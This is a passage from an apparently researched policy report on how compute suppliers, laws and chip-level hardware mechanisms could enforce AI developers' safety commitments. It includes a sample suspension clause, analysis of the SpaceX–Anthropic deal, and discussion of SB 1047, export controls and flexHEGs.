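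Even if the clause exists, it depends on whether Musk thinks Claude has harmed humanity, so it isn't a right to enforce a promise. Anthropic could lose the compute without breaking any of its commitments. It could also train a model past the threshold at which it promised to stop without triggering the clause, because an unreleased model has probably not harmed anyone yet.

The undefined trigger matters more because SpaceX competes with Anthropic. If SpaceX might reclaim the chips whenever Grok needed them, Anthropic would gain less by behaving well, which would weaken the threat just as false alarms would. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. His doubts were about Musk's history of changing his mind, not the provision.

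Musk has since weakened the threat. In July, a day after SpaceX released Grok 4.5, he pledged never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026). If SpaceX keeps that pledge, it can't impose much of a sanction. The pledge may not be legally binding, but it shows how easily a supplier can publicly weaken a threat when no one else has to agree.

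SpaceX also has more to lose now. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting out compute now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. In November Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, though *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) stresses that this is not a confirmed order.

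Outsiders can't easily check whether the contract contains a safety clause. In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it didn't need to file the Anthropic agreements because it didn't depend on them, partly since either side could leave and partly since it could "easily" find other customers for the capacity. Schelling's house buyer gains from his bet only if the seller knows about it. Similarly, a secret enforcement clause couldn't reassure Anthropic's rivals or the public, though it might deter Anthropic.

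### A sample clause

A contract to enforce a promise would have to specify much more than Musk did. The draft below covers the opening example, in which a developer promises to pause if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It assumes the parties choose New York law, which companies can do for contracts worth at least $250,000 even if neither is based there. The trustee is an independent non-profit that signs the contract. The evaluator works inside the developer, and neither company can dismiss the panel.

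1. *Commitment.* The developer will stop training any model that reaches the biological threshold in its safety policy until it has the safeguards that the policy requires. The policy applies as it stood when the parties signed. The developer may tighten it at any time but needs the trustee's written consent to loosen it for the purposes of this contract.
2. *Trigger.* The developer breaches this clause if it trains the model for more than 48 hours after a listed test shows that the model has reached the threshold. It also breaches the clause if it misses the deadline for a listed test or withholds a result from the evaluator.
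3. *Determination.* The evaluator, the trustee or the supplier may refer a suspected breach to the panel, which will decide within ten days. In the meantime, the panel's chair may order the supplier to stop the training run and keep a saved copy.
4. *Cure.* The developer has 14 days to run a missed test or hand over a missing result. It has no cure period for continued training.
5. *Sanction.* If the developer doesn't correct a testing or reporting breach in time, the supplier will deliver no new capacity. If the panel finds that the developer continued training, the supplier will suspend all the machines used for training and research. It will suspend the whole service only if the panel finds that the developer hid the run, moved it elsewhere or released the dangerous model.
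6. *Existing users.* During a partial suspension, the supplier will keep running the models that the developer had already released. Before a full suspension, it will give hospitals and other listed users 30 days to switch.
7. *Payment.* The developer will keep paying its minimum charges. If the supplier rents the idle machines to somebody else, it will credit that income to the developer, minus its costs.
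8. *Restoration.* The supplier will restore service within two days of the panel finding that the developer has ended the breach.
9. *Waiver.* The two companies may not waive, amend or replace this clause without the trustee's written consent. The trustee will publish its reasons for each decision.
10. *Liability.* The supplier will owe the developer nothing for following an order of the panel or its chair. If it suspends service under this clause without such an order, it will compensate the developer up to an agreed limit.

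Suppose the developer keeps training after the test result arrives on a Monday morning. The evaluator sees the result that day and refers the case on Wednesday, when the 48 hours run out. If the chair orders the supplier to stop the run on Thursday, the developer will have gained about three days of training. Under SpaceX's notice period, it would have gained three months.

The sanctions get more severe as the breach gets worse. Starting with the mildest sanction and escalating if the developer does nothing could be too slow, because a developer can finish a training run while its supplier refuses to deliver new chips. Refusing new capacity suits a missing test, where the supplier has time to wait.

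A developer that continued training would lose about 26% of its total compute if it got 40% of its compute from this supplier and used 66% of that share for training, research and internal work. Its customers would notice little at first. The developer might try to keep more machines by claiming that those used for training were serving users, so the supplier should be able to limit the connections between the machines it leaves running.

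The draft doesn't cover inconclusive tests, which is a serious gap because Anthropic has had difficulty showing whether its models had reached a threshold. If an inconclusive result stopped training, honest developers could face long, needless pauses. If it had no consequence, developers would have a reason to run inconclusive tests. A reasonable compromise might be to require a second test, designed by the evaluator, within 30 days and to stop training if the developer doesn't run it.

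Clause 1 locks in the policy as it stands on the day of signing, which stops the developer from quietly weakening a promise but also preserves any mistakes. Holden Karnofsky's worry about badly written commitments applies more strongly to a contract that runs until 2036. The trustee can consent to a change, but it needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or making an excuse to weaken the policy.

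### Who should be able to waive the right

In the earlier model, the developer and supplier would usually both prefer a private deal to a suspension after a breach. Contract law makes such deals easy because the parties to a contract can generally agree to change it. Many contracts provide that a party does not lose a right by failing to use it once. This helps a supplier that overlooks one breach and wants to act on the next, but it does not make a supplier act if it never wants to. New York law also lets the parties require any change to be in writing, but two willing companies can easily meet that requirement.

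Someone else therefore has to hold part of the right to enforce, but realistically it can't be the public. New York courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties clearly meant to give them an enforceable right, and a clause for the benefit of humanity would probably fail this test.

A named non-profit has a better chance. Under general principles of American contract law, the parties can agree at the outset that they won't remove an outsider's rights without its consent. Having the non-profit sign the contract, as the trustee does here, is safer still, because the other two parties could not remove its rights through a later deal between themselves.

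An enforcement right should sit with someone whom the developer's founders can't overrule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be a poor choice, even though its trustees are financially disinterested. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks that it looks more like a governance body than a safety body. The trust can also elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board, so it would be ruling on decisions that its own appointees may have approved.

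People who want to make credible promises to AI systems face a similar problem, since an AI cannot go to court. In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), one commenter suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The commenter warns that the law isn't set up to bind trustees to such a mission, so the foundation would also have to choose people who cared about it. Nardo now thinks most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from the legal mechanism. Supplier enforcement may also depend more on the people involved than on the contract, because a trustee could consent to every waiver and still comply with clause 9.

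The contract can still make weak enforcement harder to hide. Under the draft, once the panel finds that the developer continued training, the supplier must suspend the training machines unless the trustee has consented to a waiver, so nobody at the supplier has to decide whether to confront a customer. The contract could also require both companies, for a year after a breach, to tell the trustee about any new order, discount or investment between them. This would make it easier to spot a developer rewarding a lenient supplier, though it wouldn't prevent the reward.

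The developer must also be unable to avoid enforcement by ending the contract. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could drop a strict supplier almost as easily as SpaceX could drop Anthropic. A contract with an enforcement clause would need to run for a long term, or at least bar the developer from giving notice while the panel is considering a case.

### What a court would enforce

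If the supplier ignored the panel, the trustee would have to sue. The trustee would have trouble winning damages, because it loses nothing itself when a developer trains a dangerous model. It would do better to ask for a court order requiring the supplier to carry out the suspension. Judges can be reluctant to supervise complicated work, but an order to stop providing a service is fairly simple to supervise.

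The parties could instead agree in advance on a sum that the supplier must pay if it fails to act. New York courts enforce such a sum, called *liquidated damages*, if the actual loss is hard to calculate and the amount is reasonable in relation to the probable loss. They don't enforce a penalty meant to frighten someone into performing. The sole purpose of the payment here would be deterrence, and most of the harm would fall on people who haven't signed the contract. A court could therefore refuse to enforce a multibillion-dollar payment to a small non-profit, or a similar fine on the developer.

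A safer approach is to build the incentive into the price. The developer could pay slightly more for its compute and receive a rebate for every quarter without a breach. A judge could still treat this as a disguised penalty, but businesses often pay different prices according to performance. Continuing to charge a developer while it is suspended could also look like a penalty, which is one reason for clause 7 to credit the developer with the income from other customers.

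The supplier will probably worry most about a claim for wrongful suspension. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a supplier of 40% of Anthropic's compute suspended all of that supply for ten days, and revenue fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $730 million. Clause 10 protects a supplier that follows an order, but not necessarily one that supplied false records to get it, because New York courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. This limit is useful when the supplier is also a competitor.

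A developer facing suspension would immediately ask a judge to block it. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether money could later make up for the damage, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The developer could plausibly argue that a long suspension would ruin it. But if the judge took six weeks to decide and ordered the machines kept running in the meantime, the developer might finish the model before the ruling.

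The contract could provide that training stays suspended during any dispute, that released models keep running, and that an arbitrator hears the case within days. A court considering an emergency order doesn't have to follow these terms, but it would probably find them more reasonable than a full suspension, since the developer would keep much of its revenue and a saved copy of the training run.

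Bankruptcy could suspend the supplier's right to enforce when the developer is most desperate. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, creditors and suppliers must generally stop acting against it unless the court gives permission. A supplier also can't usually end a contract merely because the customer has become insolvent. A safety breach is a different reason, but the supplier would be unwise to cut off a bankrupt developer without asking the court first. The bankruptcy code makes an exception for government agencies enforcing safety law, so they have more freedom to act. If the supplier went bankrupt instead, it could ask the court for permission to abandon the contract, including its duty to enforce.

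A buyer might also acquire the developer's models and move them to a different cloud. The contract could require the developer to bind any buyer to the same commitment, but a bankruptcy court can often approve a sale of assets free of earlier claims. The trustee would have to object before the sale, and might lose.

### What loans, escrow and the AGI panel can teach

Lenders have long used contracts to make borrowers keep promises about their conduct, called *covenants*, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. A borrower that breaks a covenant may have time to fix the breach before the lender can demand full repayment. Lenders often waive the breach in return for a fee or stricter terms. This is fair when a lender is risking its own money, but a cloud provider that sold a waiver of a safety promise would be charging for a risk that other people bear.

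Loans from several lenders offer a better model. A waiver usually requires the agreement of lenders holding a majority of the debt, so one friendly lender can't release the borrower alone. Waiving the most important terms may require the consent of every affected lender. Some loans also raise the interest rate when a borrower misses an environmental target. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point on the roughly $35 billion borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic would cost $87.5 million a year. That wouldn't deter a breach worth $2 billion to the developer, but lenders would have little reason to forgo the extra interest.

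A deposit held in escrow could provide a larger sanction. The developer would give money to a neutral agent, who would return it when the contract ended or, if the panel found a breach, pay it to a public safety fund. In the discussion of Nardo's proposal, another commenter points out that with an escrow agent, the people who judge the outcome aren't tempted to keep the money. But the developer would have to provide the full deposit at the start, and with the earlier model's figures, it would have to exceed $4 billion to deter a breach.

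The escrow agent has no business relationship with the developer to protect, so it has less reason to hesitate before paying out the deposit than a cloud provider has before suspending a customer. But it can't stop a training run, and a court might refuse to enforce the forfeiture because it considers it a penalty. Escrow would work better as an addition to suspension than as a replacement for it.

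Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is a precedent for letting outsiders decide whether an AI system has passed a threshold. Under the companies' earlier contract, their rights would change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match humans across most valuable work. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They renegotiated the deal in April 2026, so the panel may no longer have this role.

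The arrangement shows that two large AI companies were willing to let experts settle a vague technical question when a lot of money was at stake. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to declare AGI, and the panel was a check on declaring it too early. A developer under a safety clause has a reason not to declare anything, so a panel that waited for the developer's declaration might never meet. The draft therefore lets the evaluator, the trustee and the supplier start a case.

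### What would persuade a supplier to sign

A supplier may be more willing to enforce a promise than it was in the earlier model. In that model, it did nothing because the lost profit and expected liability from acting outweighed the $0.5 billion in reputational damage from inaction. If clause 7 keeps the developer paying during a suspension and clause 10 removes the liability, the supplier no longer faces either cost and would rather suspend the developer, even without a penalty for inaction.

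This result assumes that the supplier ignores future sales. A developer that resented a suspension could place its next order elsewhere, and if the supplier expected to lose more than $0.5 billion in profit from this, it would again prefer to do nothing. Clause 7 can't protect interests like SpaceX's hope of selling Anthropic another 10 gigawatts. The trustee's veto would still matter, because the developer could offer the supplier a better deal than the contract provides.

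The developer could also pay the supplier an annual fee to monitor and stay ready to act. The fee should not depend on how many breaches the supplier reports, because a bonus for each suspension would give the supplier a reason to refer weak cases.

The developer could also agree to indemnify the supplier against claims brought by the developer's customers. Insurance could cover the cost of an order that later turned out to be wrong. With the invented error rates used earlier, an honest developer has about a 6% chance of a wrongful declaration in a year. If each one cost $730 million, though most partial suspensions should cost less, the average annual loss would be about $44 million, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. But nobody has a record of such suspensions from which to estimate the real risk, and an insurer would probably not cover a supplier that acted without an order.

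Investors could ask for such a clause, though Anthropic's new shareholders have limited power to insist. The company raised about $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Lenders are in a stronger position because they can refuse to finance the next chip purchase unless the supply contract contains the clause. They might want the clause if they thought a serious accident would destroy the value of their loan, but they would also worry that a suspension would stop the payments.

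Suppliers should find it most practical to ask for a right to enforce before they commit new capacity, when the developer needs it and the supplier doesn't yet depend on the income. But a competitor might offer similar chips without the clause, and a developer that expected to break its promise would pay extra for them.

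## Laws that would require suppliers to enforce

A law could require every supplier in a country to impose the same terms, so a developer couldn't escape enforcement by switching to a more lenient supplier there. It would also prevent a developer and its supplier from privately agreeing to drop those terms. However, the government could then waive enforcement, and it may have its own reasons to do so.

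Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law requiring suppliers to enforce AI developers' commitments. Some proposals have come close, but most either cover only foreign customers or don't specify when a supplier should cut off a developer.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. A provider would have four roles.

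| Role | What the cloud provider does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its buildings, machines and network, and so the models on them | May set security standards |
| Record keeper | Keeps selected records of its customers and their usage | Requires the records by law when it needs them |
| Verifier | Checks who its customers are and whether their declared usage is accurate | Asks for checks and investigates suspected violations |
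| Enforcer | Restricts or cuts off a violator's compute | Sets the rules and issues rulings for the provider to carry out |

As an enforcer, the provider would mostly follow rules the government had set in advance. If it found a violation itself, it would report the customer, restrict its compute or do both. The government could also tell it to carry out a specific decision, such as denying a developer a licence. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could write safety requirements into its own terms of service and enforce them without government instruction, which is the contractual approach.

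After a violation, the provider could shut the customer out completely. It could also stop a single job, reduce the customer's compute, slow it down until an approval arrives, or fine the customer. The fine is the oddest option because a provider that kept the money would profit from finding violations.

The provider could also act before training starts, by withholding large amounts of compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. Requiring approval first is safer than relying on the provider to suspend a run that has already begun, because the developer cannot train while the regulator is deciding. But an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless projects for months.

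Cloud providers could suspend an account or switch off a named cluster on their own. But they generally can't see which model a job is training, so they would need help from the developer, or from an evaluator inside it, to carry out an order to stop a particular model.

After a developer releases a model for download, a cloud provider could still refuse to run it at large scale. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests a "phone line" between law enforcement and cloud providers, and registration of models that customers run at large scale. It also suggests checking the identity of some riskier customers, such as new ones renting more than 1,000 chips for three months. A thousand chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, or about 3% of the 10<sup>26</sup> training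 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The checks would therefore cover many customers who couldn't train a frontier model but might run a dangerous one.

Heim and colleagues concede that the US government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later do harm, and that its existing powers didn't cover American developers' models. New legislation would have to specify when developers may use compute at a given scale, divide authority between regulators and providers, and give developers a way to appeal. Developers might also move to countries without such rules, and the cost of compliance could keep smaller companies out of the market.

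They are most worried about providers that own a developer or have close financial ties to one, since both companies gain from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme, licences for the providers themselves and perhaps antitrust limits on the partnerships. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has risen in value since 2024, which adds to the worry, and a government that made Amazon an enforcer would have to watch it closely.

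### Attaching conditions to chip sales

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, said the United States should make sure "any consumer of Nvidia chips signs up to at least the voluntary commitments" (Gordon 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*). He meant the White House commitments, which Inflection had signed that July. He thought Congress was very unlikely to pass AI legislation, and he saw Nvidia's chips as a way for Washington to impose standards on the rest of the world.

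A seller can easily check whether a customer has signed the commitments, but Wang and colleagues' scores for the companies that signed suggest that a signature is weak evidence of later conduct. Under Suleyman's rule, a developer could sign the commitments, ignore them and go on buying chips, unless the government also made each new delivery depend on evidence of compliance. Even that condition wouldn't enforce a pause, because the White House commitments didn't include a promise to pause.

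The rule would also miss developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, unless it made Microsoft or Amazon, which would sign as the buyer, pass the condition on to them. Google could avoid much of the rule's effect by using the chips it designs itself. Nvidia could also have lost sales, since China provided up to a quarter of its data-centre revenue at the time. It declined to comment on the proposal but signed the White House commitments later that month.

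Microsoft had suggested a stronger condition in May 2023, when its blueprint *Governing AI* recommended licensing the most capable models and the data centres that run them, and requiring cloud providers to know their customers. An agency can refuse or revoke a licence, so a developer has to keep complying after it receives one. Licensing would also suit Microsoft, which could afford the legal costs more easily than a new cloud company could.

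### The American rule on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared it to the identification programmes that banks have long run. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces much of the proposal's text.

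A provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and verify its identity before opening an account. It would also have to identify the people behind a company, including anyone who owned at least 25% of it. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. If it couldn't establish who a customer was, it would follow its written procedures on whether to refuse, restrict or close the account.

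The rule went beyond identification and reports on training runs. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes "special measures" that would let the government prohibit or attach conditions to cloud services for particular foreign countries and people. The government could have used these measures to cut customers off through their suppliers, but in response to malicious cyber activity, not broken safety promises.

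The rule would also barely have affected the leading American developers, because a provider would have had no further duties once it had confirmed that a customer and its owners were American. Amazon would have had to verify the identity of a small Belgian research group opening a trial account, but would not have had to report anything if Anthropic had trained a dangerous model.

Smaller infrastructure companies thought the rule covered too much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) told the department that its definition of a cloud service had no "coherent and rational scope", and that the department hadn't explained well enough what a "risk-based" identification programme would require. Heim and colleagues wanted to avoid such a broad scope by regulating only customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model.

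The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025, and part of the rule's legal basis no longer exists. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirms that President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the reports on training runs. The notice still lists the 2021 order behind the identification duty, and it continues the national emergency on which that order depends. The rule does not appear in a summary of the 2026 agenda of trade regulations by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission doesn't prove that the department has abandoned the rule.

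### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's legislature came closer to making cloud providers enforcers when it passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered anyone operating a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a customer wanted enough compute to train one of the very large models the bill regulated, the operator had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. These duties applied to both American and foreign customers.

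The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run its models, but the bill didn't say when it should do so. An operator with that ability would have complied with the law even if it never used it against a developer that had broken all its promises. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order, though that would have taken time.

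The required shutdown also covered everything the customer was running, including models that hospitals might depend on, so an operator would have hesitated to use it. The bill could have made the threat more believable by requiring an ability to suspend training alone.

The maximum penalty for an operator was $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for a series of related violations. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $30 million a day, so they reach $10 million in roughly eight hours. In the earlier model, the supplier would suspend a developer only if it expected a penalty of more than $1 billion.

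Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. When the legislature tried again the next year with SB 53, it left out the duties of cloud providers, although Newsom's objection had not focused on them.

### Conditions on exported chips

The US government already has a strong way to put conditions on chip sales, because exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. A licence can limit who may use the chips and for what. If an exporter violates a condition, the government can revoke the licence and seek a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction.

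Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (March 2026) described draft US regulations that would require permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. The rules would give the US government broad control over whether other countries could build large AI data centres, and under what conditions. The report warned that officials could change the draft substantially or shelve it.

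Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary still lists a final rule on the secure export of AI chips among those the department expected to issue within a year. A rule on transactions involving data centres is further off. Policy has also moved towards looser export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications for advanced chips, and the agenda's list of completed rules includes one that made it easier to export certain chips to China and Macau.

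The government could use these licences to enforce safety promises. It could allow an exporter to supply a foreign data centre only if the operator agreed to suspend service to any developer that the department found had broken its own published safety policy. This would cover machines that American developers use abroad, such as those OpenAI plans to use in Abu Dhabi. To check that the chips had stayed in place, officials might use the location features that some bills in Congress would require (see the next section).

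Chips installed in a Memphis data centre don't need an export licence, so if the US government put safety conditions only on exports, a developer could do its riskiest training in the United States, where American companies have most of their largest clusters. Heim and colleagues suggest using chip exports to persuade other countries to supervise their own cloud providers, on the model of the international rules against money laundering. American diplomats would struggle to argue for this if the United States didn't require something similar of its own providers.

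### What current law does instead

California's SB 53, which makes a developer's published safety framework binding, regulates the developer directly. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This appears to let it weaken a promise and start training before telling the public.

California's SB 53 gives suppliers no role. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but the state can keep these reports out of public records, and the law doesn't require anyone to share them with the developer's cloud provider. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to resemble California's law more closely, also puts its duties on developers. A cloud provider can rent machines to a developer that is violating both laws without violating either law itself.

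The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can ask for access to a model, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

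In the earlier model, a breach has a one-in-two chance of being declared, so a $2 billion fine would cost the developer $1 billion on average. That isn't enough to deter a breach worth $2 billion. A fine of 10% of revenue, about $6.7 billion, would be enough, but it would still come too late to stop the training run.

If the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, cloud marketplaces there would presumably have to stop selling it, and the developer would lose revenue. But the AI Act doesn't require a cloud provider to shut down a training run. It also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it is a poor way to stop an American developer from training a dangerous model in Tennessee and using it only internally.

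### What banks' experience suggests

Banking law shows that a government can make a large company act against its paying customers. For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. The penalties for failing to do so can be large enough to get a board's attention. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

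But banks face a much greater penalty for reporting too little than for reporting too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, more than investigators could examine closely. Cloud providers with a handful of frontier customers would file far fewer, but if the law covered every customer, they would have the same incentive as banks to report whenever they were in doubt.

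Banks have also closed accounts to avoid the risk and expense of checking them, a practice called *de-risking*. In 2015 a Californian bank that handled a large share of money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of the companies that sent the transfers, after regulators had criticised its controls. Most of those companies' customers were sending money to relatives. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that the practice particularly affected small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and some foreign banks. It also found that profit was a major reason, since a small account may not earn enough to pay for the checks.

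Penalties for missed violations could similarly lead cloud providers to refuse small customers that are almost certainly harmless while keeping the frontier developers the law was written for. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a provider expects a $500 million penalty if it fails to notice a violation. A small foreign laboratory brings in $200,000 of profit a year, and the provider thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory is hiding a violation. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the provider refuses the account. A frontier developer brings in $1 billion of profit and has a 5% chance of a violation that the provider would miss. The expected penalty is $25 million, so the provider keeps the customer.

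A high compute threshold would protect most small customers. The law could also limit providers to narrow duties, such as checking that a large customer has filed the required documents and obeying the regulator's orders. Then a provider wouldn't have to pay $500 million for failing to guess what a customer was doing, and it would have less reason to refuse customers who looked unusual.

### Promises negotiated with the government

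The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. It often lets a deal go ahead if the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk, for instance by restricting who can see sensitive data. The law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author led a team that negotiated them.

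The article applies this standard to the White House Accord of September 2026. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls. The author says a government lawyer would strike out those words immediately because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only near the end, where they commit to meeting regularly. A CFIUS agreement would use "shall", and it would typically name the people responsible, set deadlines for reports and give an outside monitor access.

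Companies accept these terms because the government can otherwise block a deal they want. If a company breaks the agreement, the committee can fine it or, in serious cases, reopen its review, which may end with the president ordering the investor to sell. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million fine against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. That was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue, so the threat to reopen a deal probably matters more than the fines.

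When an American developer rents chips from an American company, there is usually no foreign deal for the government to approve. A government that wanted similar agreements from developers would need to offer something else, such as permission to operate a very large cluster or a connection to the grid. The agreement could list the developer's suppliers and what each must do if the government found a breach. Unlike Suleyman's signature, it would be specific to one developer, and the government could renegotiate it as the technology changed.

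However, CFIUS agreements are mostly confidential, and a secret commitment can't reassure a developer's rivals. A government could publish the commitment, the sanction and what would trigger it, while keeping the details of the developer's security private.

### What a workable law would need

A government that can order Amazon to stop serving a developer could usually order the developer to stop training instead. Most American developers would probably obey, since their executives would risk prison for defying a court. A supplier's duty is mainly useful as a backup when the developer is abroad, conceals the training run or has lost control of its own system. It also helps when a developer keeps training while it challenges an order in court.

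The supplier should have to act only after the regulator formally finds a breach, except in simple cases such as a missing notification. Suppliers would then need to do less monitoring, so the law would raise fewer of the constitutional problems described earlier. The regulator would judge the developer by the developer's own published framework, as in California, but a revision that weakens the framework should take effect only 30 days after the developer publishes it.

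The government could also set a numerical rule for how developers use their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that developers might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside users and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors could check those percentages more easily than they could decide whether a model was dangerous, and a supplier could reduce a developer's capacity after a confirmed violation. But the rule would also bind developers that had never made such a commitment.

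A supplier that is only permitted to suspend a developer probably wouldn't do so, as in the earlier model, so the law should require suspension once the regulator has made its finding. The order should also go to all the developer's suppliers, so that the developer can't resume the run elsewhere or punish a compliant supplier by switching to one that disobeys.

A law that requires suppliers to enforce developers' commitments could also protect them from lawsuits over what they do in good faith to comply. American sanctions law already has such a clause, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct domestic industry, protects companies that follow its orders. In the earlier model, immunity cut the expected penalty needed to make a supplier act from just over $1 billion to just over $500 million.

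A supplier that acts without an order deserves less protection, because it may be trying to hurt a competitor. American law shields online services from liability when they block material they consider objectionable, but in 2019 a federal appeals court held that this protection didn't cover a security company accused of blocking a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. A law on compute might reasonably give suppliers 72 hours of immunity in an emergency, and only if they report the suspension to the regulator at once. After that, they would have to get an order or restore service.

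**Penalties for inaction.** A fixed fine would soon become too small to matter. The law could instead fine the supplier twice its daily revenue from the developer for each day it ignored an order. Under its minimum contract with Anthropic, Amazon would owe about $60 million a day, and the total would pass $1 billion on the seventeenth day. Because the developer might offer to cover the fine, the law should make it a crime to pay a supplier to disobey an order. Executives could also face contempt proceedings.

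**Notice and appeal.** The order should name the machines, give reasons and set an end date. In an emergency, the regulator might suspend training for ten days before a hearing, provided the developer could keep a saved copy of the run and a judge had to approve any extension. Released models should normally stay online. Even when a released model is the problem, the regulator might exempt essential users. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a developer restricts access to a misused model for everyone except approved customers, such as the emergency services.

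These laws would still depend on the government's willingness to act. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a worldwide rule on AI chip exports, days before companies had to comply with it. A future administration could be just as reluctant to find a politically connected developer in breach. Congress could set the regulator a deadline for ruling on each referral from an evaluator, and let state attorneys general sue if the regulator missed it. A court could then order the regulator to rule, but would rarely dictate the ruling.

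## Chips that enforce limits themselves

Under contracts and laws, somebody still has to decide after a breach whether to cut off the developer. A *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a function built into the chips, could settle that question in advance. A developer would accept a limit while it was still far from reaching it, and its chips would then block any work that exceeded it.

If nobody at the supplier can lift the limit, the developer can't pay the supplier for a waiver. The chips would also prevent a breach instead of punishing it, so a penalty would no longer need to outweigh the developer's gain. But they would enforce a badly written limit just as strictly as a good one.

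### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The most detailed proposal is for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. They had agreements between rival countries in mind, but rival companies could use the same design.

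Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could measure the AI chip's work and block it. The design would be open source so outsiders could look for hidden functions.

Developers spread the training of one model across many thousands of chips, so no single guarantee processor could count all the computation. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its chip's results. If one chip contributed 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to a set of weights and another contributed 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, the receipt for the combined weights would show 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A developer could then prove that a model's total was below a cap without revealing the exact figure or how the model worked.

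The guarantee processor could also store a ruleset. If the ruleset capped training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, for example, the processor would block any operation that took a model's total past the cap. People chosen in advance could change the ruleset by signing an update with their digital keys.

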